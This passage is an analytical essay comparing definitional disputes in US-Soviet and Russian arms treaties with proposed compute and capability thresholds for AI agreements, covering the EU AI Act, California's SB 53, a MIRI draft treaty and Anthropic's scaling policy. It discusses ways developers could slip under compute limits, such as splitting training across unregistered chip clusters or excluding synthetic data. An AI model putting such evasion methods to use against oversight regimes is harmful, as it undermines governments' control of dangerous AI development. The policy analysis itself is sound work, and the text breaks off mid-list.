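The Yars missile, which Russia first tested in May 2007, again raised the question of what counted as a new type. An archived version of Wikipedia's *RS-24 Yars* states that Russia declared it a new type because START I prohibited adding warheads to an existing one. The same article reports that US Air Force intelligence regarded it as a Topol-M, an existing missile. The Federation of American Scientists also described Yars as essentially a Topol-M with a bus modified to carry several warheads.

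If that description is right, Russia had a weak case, because a different bus was not one of the changes that made a missile new. A heavier payload would have made it new only if the first stage's length had also changed. But the description is too general to rule out a change of 5 or 10 percent in the missile's measurements. START I expired in December 2009, before Russia deployed Yars in large numbers. Under its successor, New START, the two sides counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, so the number no longer depended on the missile's type.

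Russia kept to the main limits of START I throughout the treaty's 15 years, according to a State Department finding quoted in the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading*. Some long-standing questions about inspection and verification were still open when the treaty expired. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, said the two governments had dropped all of these questions (The Moscow Times, 2010). Senator John McCain objected that they remained unresolved, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. He was right, but they were much less serious than exceeding the limits on weapons would have been.

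### New START and the weapons its terms missed

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave the two sides seven years to reduce their forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Either side could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons.

When the seven years ended in 2018, Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine launch tubes and a number of B-52 bombers, arguing that American crews could reverse the changes. The United States answered that its conversions met the treaty's requirements. The two sides disagreed about whether a tube was "incapable" of firing a missile if it could not do so in its present state, or only if restoring it was also impossible or very difficult. Engineers can reverse most conversions with enough time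 and money, so a clearer rule would have had to specify how much work that should take.

Other problems came from definitions that were exact but too narrow. Evans (2021), in *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START*, points out that an ICBM had to be a ballistic missile, so a ground-launched cruise missile with the same range would not count. A boost-glide weapon, which launches on a rocket and then glides through the atmosphere, apparently would not count either. A non-nuclear ballistic missile on a submarine counted if it could fly 650 km, while a nuclear cruise missile on the same submarine could fly 6,500 km without counting.

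Negotiators had known about boost-glide weapons for decades. The commentary on START I mentions an agreed statement that the treaty's term for air-launched ballistic missiles did not cover boost-glide weapons. New START let either side raise questions about a new kind of strategic weapon with the other, but Evans was unsure whether this would bring such weapons under the limits. Evans suggested replacing "ICBM" with a term for any land-based missile that can fly more than 5,500 km, whatever its flight path. The new term would cover land-based boost-glide weapons with that range, but both governments would have to accept limits on weapons they may want to build.

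The two governments extended New START by five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Moscow would keep to the limits if Washington did. On 17 February a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to observe them, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Antiwar.com's report *State Department Official* noted that neither side had shown signs of deploying more weapons.

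In June, Schneider wrote that the United States appeared to be keeping to the limits, and cited a State Department finding that Russia had probably exceeded them more than once in the previous few years. Schneider is a severe critic of Russia, but the Russian figures were hard to check because there had been no inspections since March 2020.

### Why negotiators accept unclear terms

Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because a precise one would reveal a secret, as with the telemetry channels in SALT II. They may also do so to protect a weapon they already plan to build, as the Soviets probably did with the SS-19.

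Plans for particular weapons can also produce oddly precise definitions. START I defined an air-launched cruise missile as one tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. The American side chose that date because it had already tested the Tomahawk, a naval missile, from an aircraft before then and did not want the Tomahawk to count as an air-launched cruise missile.

Deadlines also matter. In 1972 the two sides settled the wording on silos during a summit. Evans notes that START I took more than seven years to negotiate, while New START's negotiators were under "severe time pressure" because START I was about to expire. Evans thinks this limited what they could attempt.

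Governments also have to win domestic support for an agreement. The American unilateral statement on heavy missiles let officials show Congress a limit that Moscow had not accepted. In a 1978 study, the Heritage Foundation attributed "deliberately ambiguous" language partly to competing political interests.

START I's negotiators had no effective way to verify the number of sea-launched cruise missiles, so they left these missiles outside the treaty's limits, and the two governments promised to declare how many they had. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes a compromise over what to declare. The United States wanted to include nuclear missiles with ranges below 600 km, which could threaten its coast. The Soviet Union had many of these and wanted to leave them out. The two sides agreed to exchange figures on some of them confidentially.

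### Ambiguity, capacity and enforcement

Scholars disagree about how much vague wording contributes to violations. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes, a law professor and former State Department legal adviser, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, argues that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, the reason is often ambiguous language, inability to carry out their promises, or changed conditions. The Chayeses therefore favoured sharing information, settling disputes through consultation and helping governments to comply over imposing sanctions, which they thought were costly and seldom worked well.

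George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was common, but thought this was partly because many treaties required little. They called an agreement "deep" if it required governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deep agreements create stronger temptations to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements does not show that deep ones can work without that enforcement.

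Suppose a government would gain G by violating a treaty, and that with probability p other governments would detect the violation, agree that it is one, and impose a penalty C. The government has an incentive to cheat if G is greater than p × C. Clearer wording can raise p because it leaves the violator fewer excuses.

If the gain from cheating (G) is 10 and the loss if caught (C) is 20, raising the probability of detection (p) from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the expected loss from 6 to 16, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. If C is only 8, cheating is worthwhile even when detection is certain. Better wording helps only when the other side is willing and able to respond to violations.

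The Soviet delay in dismantling 41 launchers in 1976 best supports the Chayeses' argument, since Moscow admitted the delay and corrected it after private talks. Consultation worked less well in the following decade. Everard partly blames Washington in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, arguing that it played down the Standing Consultative Commission from 1981 to 1985 while public accusations made useful talks harder. But more talks would not have helped with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow knew was illegal.

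Krasnoyarsk fits the argument about enforcement better. The Soviet Union gave up the radar after the United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while it stood. Gorbachev's wider change of policy probably mattered as well, so the case does not show that American pressure was enough. The main penalty for the 9M729 was the loss of the INF Treaty. This was a weak threat, because Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had already called the treaty a "Cold War relic" in 2007, as Schneider notes.

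Both theories can explain Russia's good record under START I. The Chayeses could point to the treaty's clear definitions, shared data and inspections. Downs and his colleagues could answer that Russia was short of money in the 1990s and would have cut its forces anyway. The record does not show which mattered more, because to meet the main limits Russia never had to give up a larger force it could afford.

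Critics of the SALT agreements, including the Heritage Foundation, argued that Moscow kept terms vague on purpose. In February 1985 the White House told officials to stress the need for "unambiguous provisions" in future agreements.

The critics were probably right about the SS-19. But the Soviets had openly refused the American definition, and the United States signed anyway. The Americans also kept some terms vague, including the rule on telemetry, for their own reasons. The Chayeses' account needs adjusting where vagueness is deliberate, because explaining a rule more clearly will not help if one side wanted it unclear.

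### Five disputes under a clearer text

The table considers how a better text might have affected the main disputes, assuming that both governments would have signed it.

| Dispute | Clearer text | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| SS-19 | A maximum volume for light missiles | The missile would have been illegal |
| SS-25 | The SS-13's weights, recorded in the treaty | Analysts would have needed to measure only the new missile |
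| Krasnoyarsk | No exception for large space-tracking radars inland | Moscow would have lost its excuse in 1983, but might still have built the radar |
| ABM reinterpretation | A statement that Article V covered future technologies | Washington could not have defended the broad reading |
| 9M729 | A fuller definition of "fuel exhaustion" | Little, without inspections |

In several cases, at least one government would probably not have signed a more exactly worded treaty. Moscow rejected a maximum missile volume in 1972, and both sides wanted to keep the exception for space-tracking radars. If Nitze remembered correctly, the Soviets also refused to ban future space-based systems, so they might not have accepted a clearer Article V.

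The Soviet Union knew the SS-13's weights, so recording them would have been technically easier. But it did not agree to exchange such data until START I, when Gorbachev was also accepting inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

The two governments could have explained "fuel exhaustion" in 1987 without giving up any weapon they wanted. But the American case against the 9M729 depended on the same missile having made both sets of test flights, and a fuller definition would not have established whether it had.

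## Defining training compute in an AI agreement

The SALT negotiators worried about missiles but limited launchers, because satellites could count launchers. Similarly, people who draft rules for AI worry about what the most advanced models can do, but most of their proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on numbers stored in a format much like scientific notation.

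### Why drafters choose compute

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the main reason for limiting training compute. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its staff would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and other governments could check the estimate by monitoring the specialised chips that large training runs need.

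Compute also correlates loosely with capability. As developers use more compute and data, a model's average prediction error falls smoothly, but its practical abilities are less predictable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model whose smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, while versions trained with at least 2 × 10²² FLOP did far better than chance.

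The article recommends using a compute threshold only to pick out models for closer examination. Some specialised models are powerful in their own field but would fall below any practical threshold. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little training compute compared with the leading language models.

### Counting one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an approximation for a common type of language model:

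training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the main run. Before that run, the developer uses another model to write some of the training text, known as synthetic data. Afterwards, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and solve harder problems, a stage called post-training.

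| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Post-training | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

Under a limit of 10²⁵, the main run alone is legal, but the total exceeds the limit by 30 percent. The developer and a regulator could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the model breaks the limit, much as the two governments did over the SS-19. According to the law-journal article, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates covered only the final main run.

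Even if the parties agree on what to count, the result is an estimate. The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. With a threshold of 10²⁵, a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore be over the line at 1.04 × 10²⁵, and one reported at 1.3 × 10²⁵ could be under it at 9.1 × 10²⁴. Any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves doubt about which side the model is on. A regulator can tolerate that doubt when it can ask the developer for its records, but two rival governments would find it harder to accept.

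An outsider would more likely estimate compute from the hardware. The guidelines give a second formula for this, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 50 percent utilisation, 2,000 of them would finish the main run in about 94 days. Inspectors who knew the type and number of chips and the dates of the run, but could only place utilisation between 30 and 60 percent, would estimate between 4.8 × 10²⁴ and 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. To narrow that range, they would need the developer's logs, as American analysts needed Soviet telemetry.

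### What belongs in the total

Chips can work with longer or shorter numbers, and developers save time by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A definition must specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole operation or half of one. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts once, whatever its precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), counts either the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit ones, whichever is higher. Under either rule, a developer can't halve the total by switching to 8 bits.

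The guidelines also deal with several kinds of work that surround the main run:

| Computation | Does the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples it later discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models whose weights it merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
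| Experiments that fail and leave only lessons for the staff | No |
| Testing the model | No |

The Commission based this list on recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts all 100, but it counts none if it discards the whole batch as a failed experiment.

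The exclusion for public data could put the hypothetical model just under the 10²⁵ threshold. If its synthetic data were publicly accessible, its counted compute would fall from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to about 9.98 × 10²⁴, although the model would be just as capable. The Commission excludes this data because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "parent" model, is harder to deal with because the compute total doesn't measure what the smaller model can do, whether or not it includes the parent's training. If the parent's training is left out, a small model could inherit much of the ability of a parent trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and still have a total of 10²⁴. But if developers had to count it, a tiny model distilled to run on a phone would have a higher total than its parent.

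Nobody counts the computation used to run the finished model, although it also affects performance. A developer can let a model work longer on each question, or generate several answers and pick the best. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, developers could get an equally capable system by using less compute in training and more when the model runs. The article also reports that many improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raise it more than a twentyfold increase would.

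### Legal definitions in Europe and the United States

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The guidelines add a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose at all. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

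"Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. To determine whether a model presents systemic risk, the developer counts the cumulative amount. For other models, the developer counts only the computation that directly changed the parameters. The published version cites paragraph 115 for the definition, but the definition is in paragraph 118.

The 10²⁵ line is easier to defend than a hard limit because it only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, but it has to supply the evidence, and its obligations continue in the meantime. START I similarly put the burden of proof on the owner of a large bomber. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, so a developer who deliberately stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ can't be sure of escaping the rules.

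The guidelines do not bind developers and are similar in that respect to the American unilateral statements of 1972. But the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, a power the Standing Consultative Commission did not have.

Many firms adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, a firm generally takes on a developer's obligations if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, a third is about 4.3 × 10²⁴. A firm that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk. This fallback gives the firm a baseline even when the original developer keeps the figure secret, whereas SALT II had no comparable fallback for the SS-13.

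The rule is less clear about a series of modifications, because the guidelines do not specify whether to add them together. Suppose three firms in turn each add training compute equal to 30 percent of the original. None adds more than a third, but together they nearly double the total. SALT II's fixed baseline prevented this sort of gradual change.

The EU obligations took effect in August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that enforcement could begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers include fines (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

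California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so the invented model's total would be about 10²⁵ under California's law and 1.3 × 10²⁵ under the EU's rules. Including integer operations is useful because a developer who trained a model in integer arithmetic could otherwise claim to have used no floating-point operations.

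President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but set a much lower one of 10²³ for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The word "primarily" left room for argument about models trained on mixed data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the governor vetoed the bill.

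### MIRI's draft and other proposed limits

The laws in Europe and California impose duties on developers whose models cross a line. MIRI's draft would prohibit the training itself. Scher and colleagues propose three lines:

- Nobody could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could carry out a post-training run above 10²³. This line is mainly for models that already exist.
- Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

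The ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that companies have already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not recall those models, so the draft allows people to keep using them but limits further training.

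MIRI's definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters. This wording would exclude generating synthetic data, which makes up almost a quarter of the invented model's total under the EU rule. The draft also sets its post-training limit per run, without specifying whether the compute from successive runs is added together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² would each fall below the 10²³ limit but total 9 × 10²³. Inspectors would still know about all ten, since each would need their approval.

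*Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of the text, lets training go ahead if the supervising body has not replied within 30 days, unless it asks for more time. Scher and colleagues' version requires written approval. Either rule is better than leaving the meaning of silence unclear, which caused much argument over SALT.

Other proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four specified a figure. These were MIRI's draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

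| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Computing speed prohibited above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

The strictest ban sets its compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, mostly because of disagreement about danger. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligent system, and argues for a low threshold because a mistake could be irreversible. The law-journal article counted over 200 models above 10²³ and argued that a threshold that low was unwarranted, since general-purpose models of that size had not posed extreme risks and regulating them would burden developers and officials.

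A limit on computing speed slows large training runs. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, about what 10,000 H100s can do at full speed, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations. A speed limit also restricts the computation available for running models, which limits on training don't cover.

To enforce its limits, MIRI's draft would require governments to register and monitor any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation.

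In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* described a weakness in this rule, which measured a group of chips mainly by its computing speed. A violator might divide a large training run among many groups, each small enough to stay unregistered. The draft already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one group might be unable to prove it was part of a larger operation. MIRI therefore also required registration for any group with more memory than 16 H100s.

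MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites, which makes discovery more likely. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. These figures suggest that evasion would still be possible, although MIRI describes the change as closing the loophole.

### Chips designed to fit a rule

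Companies have already designed AI hardware around a numerical limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits.

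Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with a similar reduction. The A800 and H800 were legal because the restrictions covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to lower only one figure. The slower connections hindered large training runs, but not severely, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

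In October 2023 the department rewrote the rule. It dropped the condition on data exchange, so the rule now covered the A800 and H800. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, so that manufacturers could not avoid the limit by making smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a new threshold of 2,400. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, then agreed a few months later to grant licences.

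Graybeal's warning about numerical limits applied to the export rule, since Nvidia designed chips to get around its limits twice in about a year. The rule's wording made this easier the first time. MIRI's amended registration rule avoids that mistake by covering any group of chips that exceeds the limit on either speed or memory. Washington could fix the export rule more easily than a treaty because it could rewrite the rule without anyone else's consent.

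### Applying the treaty record

An agreement on compute would need a numerical limit, as the dispute over "heavy" missiles showed. Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Such caps do prevent those disputes, but this one caused a dispute about measurement. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, and in 1984 the White House reported a "likely violation". The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

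The text should therefore specify both the limit and how to calculate the total, as START I did for throw-weight. It should list what counts toward the total, which logs the developer must keep and how large an error is acceptable. It can also set the limit low enough to allow for that error. If the true total may be up to 30 percent higher than the estimate and the parties want no training run above 10²⁵ operations, they can prohibit any run with an estimate above 7.7 × 10²⁴.

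An agreement also needs to record baselines. The SS-25 dispute lasted for years partly because SALT II did not record the weight of the older missile to which the SS-25 was compared. A rule on modified AI models has the same weakness if it depends on a figure that only the original developer knows. Governments could require developers to file the training compute totals for existing models, confidentially if necessary.

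MIRI avoids this problem with a fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, which inspectors can apply without knowing a model's history. But this limit permits a much larger change to a small model than to a large one. It is 10 percent of the compute used to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model, but only 0.1 percent for a 10²⁶ FLOP model. MIRI's draft does follow good practice by recording the H100's speed as a number, much as the ABM Treaty recorded the power of the Missile Site Radar.

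Exceptions that depend on purpose deserve the most suspicion, as the radar near Krasnoyarsk showed. MIRI's draft would let its technical body permit larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities the body considers safe. A government could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one. The draft reduces this risk because a government would need the technical body's authorisation, whereas the Soviet Union could start building the radar without asking anyone. The body could also supervise the run, and either the United States or China could veto its decision.

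The EU's exclusion for testing is harder to check because running a model to test it involves the same kind of computation as running it to produce training data. The two differ in what the developer does with the output, which chip records alone would not show.

The parties would also have to revise the threshold, and several drafters have planned for this. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it, so either country could restore the old threshold by refusing. If the parties expected the threshold to become too loose, they could instead agree on a schedule of reductions that would go ahead unless both countries voted to stop it.

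The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold on its own, but it has not acted quickly. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027, but the department can only make recommendations.

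A limit may also need to rise once developers can train more powerful models safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the treaty. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit. A condition such as a date is easy to verify but indicates little about whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research would be a more relevant condition, but it would invite disputes about whether it had been met.

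### How the line loses its meaning

The comparison with missiles is weakest on what a fixed quantity can achieve. SALT II's limits on throw-weight did not stop missiles from becoming more accurate, so a given weight of warheads could destroy more over time. With AI the change is much faster. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and believes the recent rate is higher. At a steady threefold rate, a line at 10²⁵ would lose its original meaning quickly:

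| Years after the parties set the line | Compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² |

After three years, a developer could build an equally capable model with less than 4 percent of the permitted compute. The EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, also faces the opposite problem already, because developers use more compute than they did then. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The Act's presumption is supposed to identify models that match "the most advanced", a standard that rises as models improve, but the threshold has stayed the same.

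A cap on compute will therefore not stop progress by itself, as Finke notes, because better data and algorithms will continue to improve models below it. To address this, MIRI's draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and allow only approved techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP. This would slow progress below the cap if it worked, but it requires a definition of prohibited research. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what "develop" meant in the ABM Treaty, even though space weapons, unlike AI techniques, have to leave the laboratory for testing.

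The parties could also keep lowering the threshold, but this would make violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually detect a data centre with 10,000 H100s that nobody is trying to hide, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. At 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, in about 23 days.

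## Defining model capability in an AI agreement

A compute limit loosens every year as developers learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations. A limit on what a model can do would not have this problem. If governments fear that AI will help terrorists make a biological weapon, they could ban any model with that ability, however its developer trained it, and leave harmless large models alone.

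Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design, so testers have to give it tasks and see how it does. As with a test of a cruise missile's range, the result is only a minimum. A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found the right instructions, tools or amount of computing time. AI researchers call the search for these conditions "elicitation".

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, because nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty limits training for this reason, but it still had to include a definition of what it was meant to prevent.

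### Superintelligence in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so superhuman in its thinking that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition gives no way to measure whether a model qualifies. Nobody could safely test whether a model can destroy humanity, and two honest governments could study the same model and disagree about whether it would succeed. The answer would also depend on how well people defended themselves, which is not a property of the model.

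The draft avoids this problem by requiring the parties to assume that any developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The version from *If Anyone Builds It* contains the same presumption. Inspectors need to establish only how much compute the developer used and whether it had authorisation. The definition gives the developer no way to rebut the presumption.

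The presumption does not apply below the training limits. If a developer stayed within those limits but found a method that made small models far more capable, the parties would have to rely on a vaguer promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The draft's technical body could specify which activities are dangerous, but either the United States or China could veto its decision. A serious disagreement could therefore end in deadlock, as happened in the Standing Consultative Commission.

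Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of "artificial intelligence" may be too broad, and say it should not cover spellcheckers. They still prefer it to one limited to machine learning, which might encourage researchers to develop methods that the treaty missed. This worry has a precedent. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that governments banned poison gas before the First World War, but only when projectiles released it. At Ypres the German army released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed.

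### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a relative standard. A general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. The recital also states that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives two ways to identify such models besides the presumption based on compute. One is evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The other is a decision by the European Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Neither the definition nor the article specifies how many models count as "the most advanced". Two honest regulators could agree on every test score, yet one might include only the best three models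 and the other the best twenty.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested a way to make the standard measurable. Their study, written for the Commission's research service but not representing its position, combines scores from several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They analysed the results of more than 30 models to find the weighting that best captured general ability. With four benchmarks, a model's score is the sum of its results, each multiplied by a weight, minus 5.25:

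| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. For illustration, the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which set the threshold at 0.99.

Suppose a model gets 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, 50 percent on GPQA-diamond, 50 percent on MATH-level-5 and 85 percent on HumanEval. Its score is about 1.04, just over the threshold. If it gets 48 percent on GPQA-diamond instead, its score falls below the threshold, to 0.97. Small differences in results can change the outcome near the threshold, but two people with the same results would reach the same answer. A regulator would still have to choose the reference model, which the study leaves to legal and political judgement.

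Hobbhahn and colleagues also wanted to spare developers unnecessary tests. At one stage, a model would be exempt if it scored below "40% and 45% respectively" on the science and mathematics benchmarks. This could mean that it must fall short on both benchmarks or on either one. A developer trying to escape the rules would prefer the second reading, since it would need to weaken the model in only one subject.

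The study recommends raising the threshold as the leading models improve, with a review every six months. A model could therefore stop having "high-impact capabilities" without changing. A moving threshold suits a law aimed at the most advanced models, but it would be a mistake in a treaty about dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one.

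### Anthropic's thresholds

AI companies have written more specific thresholds for their own use. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the EU. One of the most detailed frameworks is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out what the company will do as its Claude models become more capable.

One threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to making them. Footnotes specify that the user is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that the experts the model replaces number in the hundreds, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Like SALT II's baseline of May 1979, the fixed date keeps the standard from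 shifting as people get used to better models.

However, the policy does not specify a test for whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will determine this. It also accepts that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

Its threshold for automated AI research relies more on numbers. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI abilities improve, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training resources each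 year, so doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

Several well-informed people applied this definition in the autumn of 2026 and reached different answers:

- In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.
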